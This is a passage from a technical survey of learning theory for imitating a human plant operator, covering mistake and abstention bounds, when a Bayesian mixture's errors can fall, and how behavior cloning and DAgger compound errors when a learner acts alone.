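If these readings come at steps 1 to 3, the learner makes its three mistakes there and is right from then on. But the adversary can first hold the gauge at zero for 999 steps. All eight hypotheses predict that the operator will wait, and the operator does, so the learner is right 999 times but rules out no hypotheses. Then the gauge reads 4, 2 and 1, and the three mistakes come at steps 1,000 to 1,002. The limit of log₂ 8 = 3 mistakes holds in both runs. Littlestone wrote that, given the adversary's freedom, "we cannot say how early the learner will make the mistakes".

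This can happen at a real plant without an adversary. Pressure can stay low for months and then rise, and a perfect record at low pressure is no evidence about what the learner will do at high pressure. The hypotheses did give a warning at step 1,000, when they split four to four after agreeing for 999 steps, but the halving algorithm takes a vote and doesn't account for how close it is.

### Learners that may abstain

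*Reliable prediction* (jessicat, 2016), an entry on an AI alignment wiki, proposes that predictors in high-stakes settings indicate when they may be unreliable. Learning theorists had studied the idea since 1988 as "reliable learning", and *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gave it the form that later work built on. Li, Littman and Walsh wanted it for reinforcement learning, where a learner that can tell what it doesn't yet know can explore it.

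In their KWIK model, the learner either predicts or says "I don't know". One wrong prediction makes the run a failure, and the probability of failure must stay below a chosen limit. When the learner abstains, it sees the right answer. The adversary still chooses the situations, but the bound is now on the number of abstentions. In the plant, an abstention is a query, in which the learner leaves the decision to the operator and watches what she does.

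If the true policy is on a finite list of N deterministic hypotheses, a learner that may abstain can avoid mistakes altogether. It keeps every hypothesis that fits what it has seen. If they all predict the same action, it predicts that action, which must be right because the true policy is among them. If they disagree, it abstains and then removes those that were wrong. Each abstention removes at least one hypothesis and never the true one, so the learner abstains at most N − 1 times.

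In the worst case, the learner does need that many abstentions. Suppose there are 1,024 possible thresholds, numbered from 1, and the gauge reads 1, then 2, and so on up to 1,023. At the first reading, only the lowest threshold implies venting. The learner can't rule it out, so it has to abstain. The operator then waits, which eliminates only that threshold. The same thing happens at every reading until, after 1,023 abstentions, only the threshold of 1,024 is left. Halving makes at most 10 mistakes with this list of thresholds, and it makes none on this sequence, since waiting always has a majority or a tie.

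So ruling out mistakes at every step can replace log₂ N mistakes with N − 1 abstentions. If all hypotheses have equal prior weight w, these numbers are log₂(1/w) and 1/w − 1. The second is also the limit on a MAP learner's errors, for the same reason. In return, the owner gets a guarantee that the learner won't make a mistake at the critical step. In the eight-hypothesis game, the KWIK learner abstains at steps 1,000 to 1,002, the operator vents three times, and nothing goes wrong.

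The gap is even wider for the list with one special alarm code out of 1,024, with 1,023 abstentions against a single mistake. Abstaining may still be better there, because the mistake is failing to vent at the only code that requires it, and that failure could destroy the plant.

A learner can need few abstentions even when there are infinitely many hypotheses. Suppose the operator sets a valve to a weighted sum of 20 gauge readings, with weights the learner doesn't know. The learner abstains at most 20 times. If the new readings are a linear combination of earlier ones, it can calculate her setting exactly. Otherwise it abstains, and her setting gives it an independent equation for the weights. The learner needs more abstentions if the operator acts randomly. Li and colleagues show that estimating one fixed probability to within ε, with a chance of failure δ, takes ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) abstentions.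 Estimating how often she vents in a single kind of situation to within 0.05, with 99% confidence, would take 1,060.

### Allowing a few mistakes

In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010), Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum allowed the learner one mistake. Their basic method abstains only when the smaller side of a disagreement has at least √N hypotheses, and otherwise predicts with the larger side. Each abstention removes at least √N hypotheses, so there can be at most √N abstentions before the mistake. The mistake leaves fewer than √N hypotheses, so the learner can then avoid further mistakes by abstaining at most √N more times. For N = 1,024, the total is at most 64 abstentions, and adjusting the cutoff during learning lowers this to about √(2N), or 45. The problem is equivalent to an old puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall when you have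 only two eggs to break.

If the learner is allowed k mistakes, it abstains at most (k+1)·N^(1/(k+1)) times. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison's *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* applied a blend of the two models to a teacher's demonstrations. Zhang and Chaudhuri later extended Littlestone's trees to include abstentions, which gives the exact optimum for deterministic learners. For 1,024 thresholds, their formula gives the following:

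| Mistakes allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes and abstentions together, worst case | 1,023 | 44 | 18 | 12 | 11 | 10 |

Reducing the permitted mistakes from ten to five doesn't raise this total, since halving also needs 10. Nearly all of the increase comes from going from one permitted mistake to none. That is a good reason to allow a fraud detector a mistake or two. It doesn't help the plant's owner much, because the adversary still decides where the permitted mistake occurs. The learner predicts with the larger side when few hypotheses are on the smaller one, and the true policy may be one of those few.

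More recent work weakens the adversary. Goel and colleagues introduced a model in which ordinary situations arrive at random from a fixed distribution and the adversary inserts as many others as it likes. The learner can't tell which are which. Every mistake counts, but an abstention counts only in an ordinary situation. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives a learner for when the distribution is known. Even if the operator's threshold can be any real number, the learner makes at most 48 mistakes in a million steps, with no more than two needless abstentions on average.

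A learner that does not know the distribution may again have to abstain often to make almost no mistakes. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, prove that for a certain very simple class of hypotheses, every learner faces some adversary against which it either makes at least 1/32 of a mistake in expectation or abstains needlessly on at least half of all steps. Blanchard and colleagues show that a learner that accepts more mistakes can make fewer needless abstentions. Ignoring constants, it can balance the two at roughly 1,000 each over a million steps. That result requires the adversary to fix its insertions in advance.

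All of these guarantees need the true policy to be on the list, and a learner that may never be wrong is especially sensitive to its absence. Zhang and Chaudhuri consider a list with a single hypothesis and an operator who departs from it at most once. Say the hypothesis is "always wait". The learner can't know when the exception will come, so if it may not make any mistakes, it has to abstain at every new situation, possibly forever. In general, no finite number of abstentions is enough for such a list if the operator can depart from the hypothesis more times than the learner may make mistakes. With 1,024 hypotheses, one departure and two permitted mistakes, their bound on total mistakes and abstentions is 260.

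## 2005–2011: why a bound on the total leaves the timing open

An adversary who picks every situation can delay a learner's mistakes until late in a run. A Bayesian mixture can make its worst errors just as late without an adversary, because two hypotheses can agree for a million steps before they first differ. Its total expected error is at most ln(1/w) no matter when that happens.

### What follows from a finite total

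Suppose the true policy has a prior weight of 0.01 and the operator is deterministic. The total error is then at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, on every run and not just on average. As with squared differences, this also limits the number of large errors, so at most 46 steps can have an error above 0.1 nats. Only finitely many errors can exceed any given positive size, so the errors must eventually approach zero. But the bound doesn't determine when the large errors occur, and those 46 steps could come at the start of the run, at the end, or a year apart.

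The limit is looser for a random operator. Hutter divides the budget by both the size of the error and the accepted chance of exceeding the limit, so the chance that the error is above 0.1 on more than 4,605 steps is at most 1%.

Rathmanner and Hutter show that if the sequence is deterministic, the probability of a wrong prediction at step t is below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of steps. This corrects Solomonoff's false claim that the error at step t must shrink faster than 1/t. To see why the exceptions must be rare, suppose they made up 10% of the first N steps for arbitrarily large N. Each has an error of at least 1/N, so together they add at least 0.1 to the total error. By the time N is a hundred times larger, the new exceptions have added nearly 0.1 more. This would repeat forever, so the total error would be infinite, which contradicts the finite bound.

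Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that convergence is fast in practice if the sequence isn't too complex. For a run of fixed length, the claim is weaker than it sounds. If the total is bounded by ln 100 (about 4.6), every step from 10,001 to 1,000,000 could be an exception, with an error just above 1/t, because 1/t summed over those steps is just under ln 100. Exceptions would then make up 99% of a million-step run, though each error would be at most about 1 in 10,000. But the claim doesn't limit the size of an exception, so it also allows a step at which the learner is almost certain to be wrong, since a single step is a vanishing fraction of the run.

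### A rival that agrees until step T

Two hypotheses are enough to show how bad the timing can be. The operator always waits, and the hypothesis that she always waits has a prior weight of 0.01. A rival hypothesis has the other 0.99 and differs only in predicting that she will vent at step T.

Before step T, both hypotheses give her action a probability of 1, so the mixture does too, and its error is zero. At step T, the mixture gives venting a probability of 0.99 and waiting 0.01. She waits, so the KL divergence is ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats. The rival's weight then falls to zero under Bayes' rule, and the mixture predicts her actions exactly for the rest of the run. All the error that the bound allows occurs at step T, whether T is 1 or 1,000,000.

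Since the error here equals the bound, nobody can lower the bound without knowing more than w. The bound also can't be turned into a useful ceiling on the error at each step. If a ceiling that depends only on w and the step number is below 4.6 nats at some step, the mixture exceeds it when T is set to that step. Any valid ceiling of this kind must therefore be at least 4.6 nats at every step, which is the bound on the total. As Hutter puts it, after a fixed number of observations the total bounds "give no guarantee on the next instance".

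The mixture can put a probability of at most 1 − w on wrong actions at any one step, and with this rival it reaches that maximum at step T. The plant's owner wanted the chance of deviation at each step to be at most 1 in 10,000. Prior weight alone guarantees this only if w is at least 0.9999, but a developer that confident in one hypothesis would have little need for a learner.

Under a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit of program length, a rival hypothesis only has to be seven bits shorter than the truth to have more than 99 times its weight. Suppose an operator vents whenever the pressure is high, unless a certain alarm is on, in which case she waits. A hypothesis that leaves out the exception has a shorter program. If the exception takes seven bits to describe, the simpler hypothesis has 128 times the weight of the true one, and the two agree until the alarm first sounds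 at high pressure. If no other hypotheses are left by then, the mixture gives venting a probability of 0.992 at the one moment when she would wait. The error isn't strategically timed, since the rival is just a good summary of everything the operator has done so far.

### What a clean record changes

After any history h, the current weights act as a new prior, a fact that Lattimore and colleagues used to prove their high-probability bound. The remaining budget, which limits the expected error from then on, is therefore

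$$\ln\frac{1}{w(h)},\qquad\text{where}\quad w(h)=w\,\frac{\mu(h)}{\xi(h)}$$

is the current weight of the true policy. For a deterministic operator μ(h) is 1, and the remaining budget is exactly the original one minus the KL error so far. So only errors reduce it. A learner that hasn't made any still has all of its budget to spend.

When the truth and the rival give the operator's action the same probability, Bayes' rule leaves the ratio between their weights unchanged. In the example, the weights are still 0.01 and 0.99 after 999,999 steps without an error, and the remaining budget is still 4.6 nats. The whole log up to that point contains no evidence against the rival.

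A clean record can even make a later mistake more likely. Suppose the truth starts with a weight of 0.001 and the rival with 0.099, while the remaining 0.9 belongs to hypotheses that all fail within the first hundred steps. If step T came first, the rival would contribute only 0.099 to the chance of a wrong guess. After a hundred steps the other hypotheses are gone, leaving the truth with a weight of 0.01 and the rival with 0.99. The remaining budget has fallen from 6.9 nats to 4.6, so by that measure the learner has improved. But the rival's contribution to the chance of a wrong guess at step T has grown tenfold, because the evidence supported the rival and the truth equally.

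Observations do reduce the weight of a rival whose predictions are slightly off. If the operator vents at 91% of rises and the rival predicts 90%, the gap of 0.00057 nats per rise calculated earlier counts against the rival. Its 99-to-1 lead is gone after about 8,000 rises, and after a million its weight is negligible. To keep its weight until a late step T, a rival has to match the operator's probabilities almost exactly. A hypothesis that copies the true policy until T does this automatically.

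With a random operator, the true policy can also lose weight through bad luck, which increases the remaining budget, but how often this happens is limited. In the first example, the cautious operator vents with probability 0.9, and her true policy has a prior weight of 0.2, whose reciprocal is 5. If she vents, the weight rises to 0.39 and the reciprocal falls to 2.56. If she waits, the weight falls to 0.037 and the reciprocal rises to 27. The average reciprocal is still 0.9 × 2.56 + 0.1 × 27 = 5.

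At each step, the reciprocal of the truth's weight is multiplied by ξ(a)/μ(a), where a is her action. Averaged over what she does, this factor is the sum of the mixture's probabilities, which is 1. The reciprocal is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. A positive martingale has at most a chance δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, so the truth's weight has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its prior value. With w = 0.01, this means the remaining budget has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 9.2 nats. However, the budget need not shrink at all until the hypotheses disagree.

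### A thousand rivals

With many rivals, the size of each error depends on how their disagreements with the truth are spread across steps. In the earlier example of the waiting operator, each rival disagreed with the truth at a different step. The table compares that arrangement with two others. In all three, there are 1,000 rivals, each with the same weight as the truth and each predicting venting at only one step. The mixture samples its guesses from its own probabilities.

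| When the rivals predict venting | Chance of a wrong guess at each disagreement | Expected wrong guesses, mixture | Wrong guesses, MAP, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the same step | 0.999 | 1.0 | 1 |
| In ten groups of 100 | from 0.10 up to 0.99 | 2.9 | 10 |
| Each at its own step | from 0.001 up to 0.5 | 6.5 | 1,000 |

The mixture's total KL divergence is ln 1,001, or 6.9 nats, in every row. The bound on expected wrong guesses is also 6.9, and the mixture's expected count comes close to that only when the rivals are fully spread out.

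In that arrangement, the mixture's chance of a wrong guess rises from one disagreement to the next, and the last hundred disagreements account for 4.2 of the 6.5 expected wrong guesses. The gaps between disagreements don't affect these numbers. The last rival could predict venting the day after its predecessor or ten years later, and the mixture's chance of guessing wrong at that point would still be one half. We usually expect a learner to become more reliable with experience, and this one appears to make no mistakes between disagreements, even as its chance of error at the next one grows.

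The learner can't calculate its own error, because the error depends on which hypothesis is true. Lattimore and colleagues construct an upper limit on the error that the learner can compute from the observations alone. When all prior weights are equal, the limit is the largest squared Hellinger distance between the mixture's prediction and that of any hypothesis that is still plausible. If all the rivals predict venting at step T, the limit is zero until step T, when it jumps to 1.94, close to its maximum of 2, so the learner gets a correct warning but no advance notice.

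If each rival disagrees at a different step, the limit is also 1.94 at the first disagreement, when the true error is only 0.001. The limit stays well above zero at all 1,000 disagreements, so a plant that called the operator at every warning would call her 1,000 times.

### An endless run of ones

Solomonoff's predictor contains rivals like these for every T, because its list of computer programs includes "ones until step n, then a zero" for every n. Suppose the sequence is all ones, representing an operator who always waits or a sun that rises every morning. After n ones, how much probability does the predictor still assign to a zero coming next?

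A program for the rival needs little more than a description of n. Its weight is therefore about 2^-K(n), where K(n) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs n. Hutter proved in 2007 that the predictor's remaining probability of a zero equals this weight, up to a constant factor:

$$M(0\mid 1^n)\;\approx\;2^{-K(n)}$$

Here M is Solomonoff's predictor and 1^n is a run of n ones. For most n, the right-hand side is at most 1/n, so on most days the probability the predictor gives to a missing sunrise is very small and shrinking. But K(n) doesn't rise steadily with n. Most numbers near a million take about 20 bits or more to describe, whereas 2^20 needs only a description of 20 and an instruction to raise two to that power. The error therefore jumps whenever n has a short description. In Rathmanner and Hutter's example, the predictor gives a zero a higher probability after 1,000,000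 ones than after 982,093.

By Hutter's upper bound on K, the probability of a zero at step 2^k is at least about 1/(k·(log₂ k)²), again up to a constant factor. For k = 20 this is about 1 in 400, compared with 1 in a million or less at most nearby steps. The unknown constants could make both figures far smaller, and Rathmanner and Hutter call the chance of a zero after a million ones almost negligible. Still, the errors spike at powers of two, as in the counterexample to Solomonoff's 1/n claim, and here his own predictor produces them even on a sequence of all ones.

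Hutter calls these steps magic numbers and finds them less absurd than they look. For example, engineers expected software to fail on 1 January 2000, and the number of cells in an early embryo follows powers of two. The total bound also limits how often the spikes can be large. Rathmanner and Hutter add that people rarely know exactly how many ravens or sunrises they have seen, and that averaging over the possible counts would smooth the spikes. This is a fair reply for ravens, but it doesn't apply to a control system that logs every step, because the exact count is available.

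An imitator has a further difficulty, because its hypotheses can refer to gauge readings as well as step numbers. "Act as she does until the pressure first passes 100 bar" is a short description, even if the number of the step when that happens has no pattern. The moments with short descriptions therefore include the most dangerous ones at the plant.

For other computable sequences, Rathmanner and Hutter give a general form of the result, in which the chance of a wrong prediction at step n lies between 2^-K(n) and C·2^-K(n). The factor C doesn't depend on n, so this gives a ceiling for each step, but C can be very large. In Hutter's original version, C is 2 to the power of twice the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence. For an operator with a 100-bit program, C is 2^200, and the ceiling is below 1 only when K(n) exceeds 200. Ignoring constants, that requires a step number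 with more than 50 digits.

### When every step tests every hypothesis

Useful limits on each step exist for simpler lists of hypotheses. Suppose every hypothesis is a fixed venting rate, like a coin with a fixed bias. A rival rate of 0.5 can't match a true rate of 0.9 until step T and then diverge, because the two differ at every rise of the gauge, so each rise is evidence against the rival. Hutter states that the expected squared Hellinger distance at step n is then at most a constant times ln(1/w)/n. For w = 0.01 and n = 1,000,000, this limit is the constant times 4.6 in a million.

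Here too, a limit on each step doesn't guarantee a small total. Over a million steps, these limits sum to about 66 times the constant, while the bound on the total is 4.6 nats.

In *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, Poland and Hutter (2006) show that even a MAP learner has a small error at each step in this setting, though its total error can be large, and that the speed of convergence depends on ln(1/w) instead of 1/w. They warn that these results don't carry over to general lists of hypotheses, where a MAP learner's total loss can grow in proportion to the number of steps.

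Such a limit requires a list that excludes most realistic operators. Someone whose actions depend on the pressure, the alarms and what happened last week doesn't behave like a coin, and a list rich enough to describe her also contains competing hypotheses that match her behavior for a long time. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, accept that useful statements about particular steps are impossible when the list contains all computable hypotheses. They ask instead how much error is still to come after a given number of observations.

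### Bounds on future errors

Alexey Chernov and Hutter had published a first answer two years earlier, as Chernov and Hutter (2005), *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*. Let h be the first l observations and let $s_t$ be the error at step t, measured for instance by squared Hellinger distance or KL divergence. For Solomonoff's predictor, up to an additive constant,

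$$\sum_{t>l}\mathbb{E}[s_t\mid h]\;\le\;\big(K(\mu\mid h)+K(l)\big)\ln 2$$

The term K(μ | h) is the length of the shortest program that computes the true policy μ given the history h as input. If the history already reveals the policy, this term is close to zero.

Chernov and colleagues illustrate the gain with a sequence that repeats one image forever. The image has no pattern and contains 512 × 512 pixels, each in one of 256³ colors, so describing it takes about 6.3 million bits. Solomonoff's total bound is proportional to that number, even though anyone who has seen the image a few times expects to see it again. After the first image, the program for the rest of the sequence only has to copy it, so the new bound on all later errors is a constant.

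The two bounds are compatible because the first image contributes about 4.4 million nats of KL divergence in one step, almost all that the total bound allows. In squared Hellinger distance, even this step adds at most 2 to the total.

This gives some information about timing. If a month of observation is enough to determine everything the operator would ever do, little error can remain afterward. If the pressure was low all month, K(μ | h) still includes every bit needed to describe what she does when it is high. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that the bound doesn't assume the future will resemble the past. A future that differs from the past makes the first term larger, and the learner may still make nearly all the error that the total bound allows.

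The second term, K(l), covers a different case, in which the operator waits exactly l times and then vents at every step from then on. After l waits, a program given the history can easily compute her policy, because the switch comes right where the history ends. K(μ | h) is therefore bounded by a constant, although the learner has no way to detect that a switch is due. Chernov and colleagues prove that the learner's error at the next step alone is at least K(l) ln 2, up to a constant. For a typical l near a million, that is about 14 nats or more, and the mixture gives her actual action a probability of around 1 in a million. This can happen after a million steps without a mistake, even if the operator's complete policy fits in a few lines of code.

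The second bound replaces K(l) with a term that is small whenever the history is typical of the true policy. This required redefining K(μ | h) so that a program can't extract information from where the history ends. Under the new definition, the policy of an operator who is about to switch remains complex until she switches. The second bound improves on the first once the history contains the pattern. If she waits n times, vents once and repeats that cycle forever, then after one cycle the first bound is about K(n) bits and the second about K(K(n)). For a typical n near a million, the bound drops from 20 bits or more to a handful.

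Both bounds still limit a sum. The sum can start at any step, but all the error remaining after that step can fall on a single later one, as it does for the operator who switches. The plant's owner also couldn't evaluate the bounds during a run, because K(μ | h) depends on the true policy. Hutter noted in 2007 that nobody knew of comparable bounds for other priors or lists of hypotheses. For those, one can use the remaining budget, ln(1/w(h)), but computing it also requires knowing which hypothesis is true.

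## 2010–2024: from predicting a demonstrator to acting in its place

So far the operator has stayed at the controls. When the learner wrongly predicted that she would vent, she waited anyway and the plant kept running. Once the learner acts in her place, a wrong prediction becomes a wrong action, which changes what the gauges read next. The bounds limit a mixture's expected error, averaged over the histories the operator produces, but a learner that acts may soon reach a history she would never have produced.

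### How small errors compound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed how mistakes can compound when a learner acts in the operator's place. Suppose a learner trains on recordings of the operator (behavior cloning) and, in the situations she gets into, picks the wrong action at a fraction ε of steps. It then runs the plant alone for an episode of T steps. Until its first mistake, it is on a path she could have taken, so its chance of ever leaving her path is at most Tε. After that, it may face situations unlike any in its training and could be wrong at every remaining step. An episode has at most T mistakes, so the expected total is at most T × Tε, or T²ε.

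If ε is 1 in 10,000 and the episode has 1,000 steps, the learner makes 0.1 mistakes on average while the operator acts. When the learner acts alone, the upper bound on its average number of mistakes is 100.

Growth of this kind does occur. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a formula by Kääriäinen that fits a simple case. The operator always leaves a valve in its current position. The learner does the same, except that at each step it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of switching the valve. After one slip, the learner keeps the valve in the wrong position until it slips again. Over 1,000 steps, the valve is in the wrong position for 47 steps on average. Doubling the episode length nearly quadruples that, to 176.

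The damage from a mistake also depends on whether the operator could have recovered from it. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if she takes over immediately afterward. Ross and colleagues compare a run in which the learner acts for t steps and the operator acts for the rest with a run in which the learner acts for only t − 1 steps. The two runs differ only in who acts at step t, so their expected costs differ by at most u times the chance of a mistake at that step. Summing these differences over all T steps shows that the expected cost of a run controlled entirely by the learner is at most uTε higher than that of a run controlled entirely by the operator.

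In this bound, ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself gets into. If every mistake is like a late valve, u is about 1 and the bound grows in proportion to T. If one action can destroy the plant, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again.

### DAgger and the average it covers

A learner has to train on the situations it reaches to get a low error rate in them. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) for this. The operator first runs some episodes, and the learner trains on them. Then the learner runs episodes, and the operator labels every situation it reached with what she would have done. The learner adds these labels to its data and retrains on all of it, and the process repeats for N rounds. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the method to language models, with a teacher model in the operator's role.

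The proof treats each round as one step of an online learning problem. Let $L_i(\pi)$ be the average error per step of a policy π in the situations that the round-i policy $\pi_i$ gets into. An algorithm with low regret chooses policies such that

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L_i(\pi_i)\;\le\;\min_\pi\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L_i(\pi)+\gamma_N$$

where $\gamma_N$ shrinks towards zero as N grows. The smallest term in an average can't exceed the average, so at least one of the N policies has an error rate in its own situations no higher than the right-hand side. The same limit holds in expectation for a policy picked at random from the sequence. It doesn't cover every policy, or the last one in particular.

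$L_i$ is an average over the T steps of an episode and over all the episodes the policy might run. DAgger therefore guarantees that the learner is accurate on average in the situations its own policy reaches, but, like the mixture bounds, it doesn't specify when in an episode mistakes occur.

Even if some policy on the list is perfect, the guarantee after roughly T rounds still allows a constant number of mistakes per episode. Since $\gamma_N$ falls roughly as 1/N, lowering this bound to one mistake per 1,000 episodes would take on the order of 1,000 × T rounds. Each round needs new episodes from the same starting conditions, and early policies may do badly in them.

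In one experiment, Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a video game, on a track floating in space. When the kart fell off, the game put it back in the middle of the track. A learner trained only on a human's laps didn't improve with more data, because the laps were all alike and contained no recoveries from mistakes. The learner trained with DAgger stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. It could safely learn from situations that its own bad steering had produced, because a fall did no lasting harm. If a learner controlled someone's only chemical plant, its mistakes could do lasting harm. An accurate simulator would let it make those mistakes safely, but Cohen and colleagues doubt that one is always available. They give the example of a sales representative who emails potential clients, where nobody can restart a relationship with a client or simulate everything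 the client might need.

### Cloning whole episodes

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that learning from recordings alone is often not inherently worse than DAgger. For more than a decade, researchers had taken the T² to mean that it was. The learner in the paper chooses the policy that minimizes the sum of −ln π(a) over all recorded actions a, where π(a) is the probability the policy gave that action. This is the logarithmic loss, the usual choice for training language models. Minimizing it selects the policy under which the recorded episodes, taken whole, are most probable.

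Suppose the operator is deterministic and her policy is on a finite list Π. Let R be the most that can be at stake in one episode. After n recorded episodes, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's expected shortfall per episode is at most

$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The length of the episode doesn't appear in the limit. With 2^100 policies on the list, a million recorded episodes and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.0006 × R, whether an episode has a hundred steps or a million.

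The proof counts episodes that contain any deviation. Up to the first deviation, the learner and the operator are on the same path, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is acting. One disagreement may ruin the whole episode, but the loss can't exceed R. Errors still compound after the first one, but R already covers the worst case.

If R stands for the plant, this limits the chance of losing it, which the bounds on total error couldn't do. The limit is possible because the task restarts. A mixture that watches n episodes has a total error of at most ln(1/w), so its average per episode is at most ln(1/w)/n, or 69.3/n for w = 2^-100. Every episode comes from the same distribution, so no one can save the critical moment for the end. If emergencies arise in one episode in a thousand, a million recordings contain about a thousand of them. With a single unrepeatable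 run, n is at most 1 and the formula gives a limit of nearly 600 plants, which is useless when only one is at risk.

The result also weakens if the learner uses a separate policy for each step, because ln|Π| then grows with the length of the episode, and DAgger can do better. When the steps share one policy, Foster and colleagues prove that no method with access to the operator improves on their bound in every case. A random operator is harder to copy, and the shortfall then generally shrinks only as 1/√n. This slow term scales with how much the operator's own results vary. If only the plant's survival counts, a benign operator's results hardly vary, so the faster rate returns up to a logarithmic factor.

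In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer episodes didn't noticeably increase the learner's shortfall relative to the expert. The shortfall did grow with length when the task was to close nested brackets, but longer sequences there also required a more complex expert. The learners had the same network architecture as the experts, so they could represent the expert's policy by design, a condition called realizability. When realizability fails, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that log-loss training again produces errors that grow with the length of the sequence.

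Two papers from 2026 explain why learning from queries still often works better in practice. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider a learner that should match a noisy demonstrator's actions with the noise removed. If 1% of actions are noise, only about one 1,000-step episode in 23,000 is free of it. They prove that the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with episode length, whereas a learner that queries the noisy demonstrator in the situations the learner itself reaches needs a number that grows at most with the square of the length. In their tests on modular addition and school mathematics problems, learners that could query did much better than cloning when the demonstrator was noisy.

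Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, relax realizability. Their learner must be able to represent how much reward would follow each action if the expert took over afterward, a function that can be far simpler than her policy. They prove that this weaker assumption is not enough for learning from recordings alone, but is enough when the learner can query the expert. The number of queries in their guarantee grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is now the permitted shortfall in reward, so a shortfall of 1 in 10,000 contributes a factor of 10^16. In both papers, episodes still restart and the learner is judged by its expected total reward.

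### A mixture that learns from itself

Suppose a Bayesian mixture replaces the operator from the first step of a single run with no restarts. It draws each action from its own probabilities, then updates its weights as if the operator had taken that action. It produces a sequence of actions h with probability ξ(h), the weighted sum over all hypotheses from the derivation of the cumulative bound. A single policy drawn from the prior at the start and left to run the plant forever would produce h with the same probability. The plant's responses depend only on the actions and observations so far, so they multiply both probabilities by the same factors, and no observer could tell the two procedures apart.

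With prior weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on the three hypotheses from the first example, the mixture behaves like the cautious operator in a fifth of runs, like the undecided one in half and like the relaxed one in the rest. If it happens to wait at the first few rises, those waits are counted as evidence that the operator is relaxed, and it waits more often. Its weights settle on one hypothesis, even though its own actions carry no information about her. The mixture waits at ten rises in a row in 10.5% of runs, while the cautious operator would do so in one run in ten billion.

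The general bound follows directly. Let B be some disaster over the whole run, with probability p when the operator acts throughout. The true policy contributes wp to its probability under the mixture. The other hypotheses have total weight 1 − w, and each gives B a probability of at most 1, so

$$P_\xi(B)\;\le\;wp+1-w$$

For w = 0.01 and p = 1 in a million, the limit is just over 0.99. For w = 2^-100, it is within 10^-30 of 1, however careful the operator is. The mixture reaches the limit only if every other hypothesis is sure to cause the disaster. On a more reasonable list, most of the wrong hypotheses might be harmless. The actual probability depends on how much prior weight belongs to policies that destroy the plant, which w alone doesn't determine.

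Watching the operator before taking over helps to the extent that it raises the weight of her policy. The bound then uses the current weight w(h), and p becomes her chance of disaster from that point on. A rival policy that has agreed with hers throughout keeps the same weight relative to hers. In the earlier example, the weights therefore stay at 0.01 and 0.99, and a mixture that takes over just before step T opens the wrong valve with probability 0.99.

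*Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes the underlying mistake as a delusion, in which a sequence model treats its own actions as evidence about its task. The remedy is to treat them as interventions, so that the model updates on the results of its actions but not on the fact that it chose them. This stops the mixture from becoming more confident in a hypothesis because of its own choices, but it doesn't make the mixture safe. For example, the true policy might have a weight of 0.99, while a rival with the other 0.01 would open the wrong valve at every step. A mixture that counts its own actions as evidence follows the rival in 1% of runs. One that ignores them keeps the rival's weight at 0.01 and has a 1% chance of opening the valve at each step, so after 1,000 steps it has almost certainly opened it. The weights can only improve if the operator supplies new evidence.

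### Which distribution comes first

The cumulative bound leads to nearly the same limit by another route. Over whole runs, the KL divergence from the operator's distribution to the mixture's is at most ln(1/w). Let q be the chance of the disaster under the learner. Sorting all possible runs into those with the disaster and those without it can't increase the divergence, so if the divergence is at most C,

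$$p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\;\le\;C$$

If the operator never causes the disaster, p is zero and q can be as high as 1 − e^(−C). When C = ln(1/w), this limit is 1 − w, as before. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would require a budget C of 0.0001 nats for the entire run.

Reversing the order swaps p and q in the inequality. The table gives the highest possible chance of the disaster under the learner when the budget is 1 nat.

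| Chance with the operator acting | Limit, operator's distribution first | Limit, learner's distribution first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 63% | 5.9% |
| Zero | 63% | 0 |

The KL divergence penalizes the learner for missing what the operator does if her distribution comes first, and for doing what she never does if the learner's comes first. Even with the learner's distribution first, the protection grows only slowly as p, the probability of disaster under the operator, falls. With a budget of 69.3 nats in this order, keeping the learner's risk to 1% would require p to be about 10^-3,013. An ordinary mixture has no finite budget in this order if any hypothesis on its list might do something the operator never would.

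The order also affects what a learner does when it can't match the operator exactly. Suppose the operator sets a valve to about 20% or about 80% open, equally often, and never near 50%, where the pipe would burst. If the learner can only represent a single bell curve, minimizing the divergence with the operator's distribution first gives a wide curve centered on 50%. Putting the learner's distribution first gives a curve centered near 20% or 80%. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) argues for the second choice in cases like this. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) also describes it as safer, though the learner then shows less variety than the expert and might, for example, always pick 20%.

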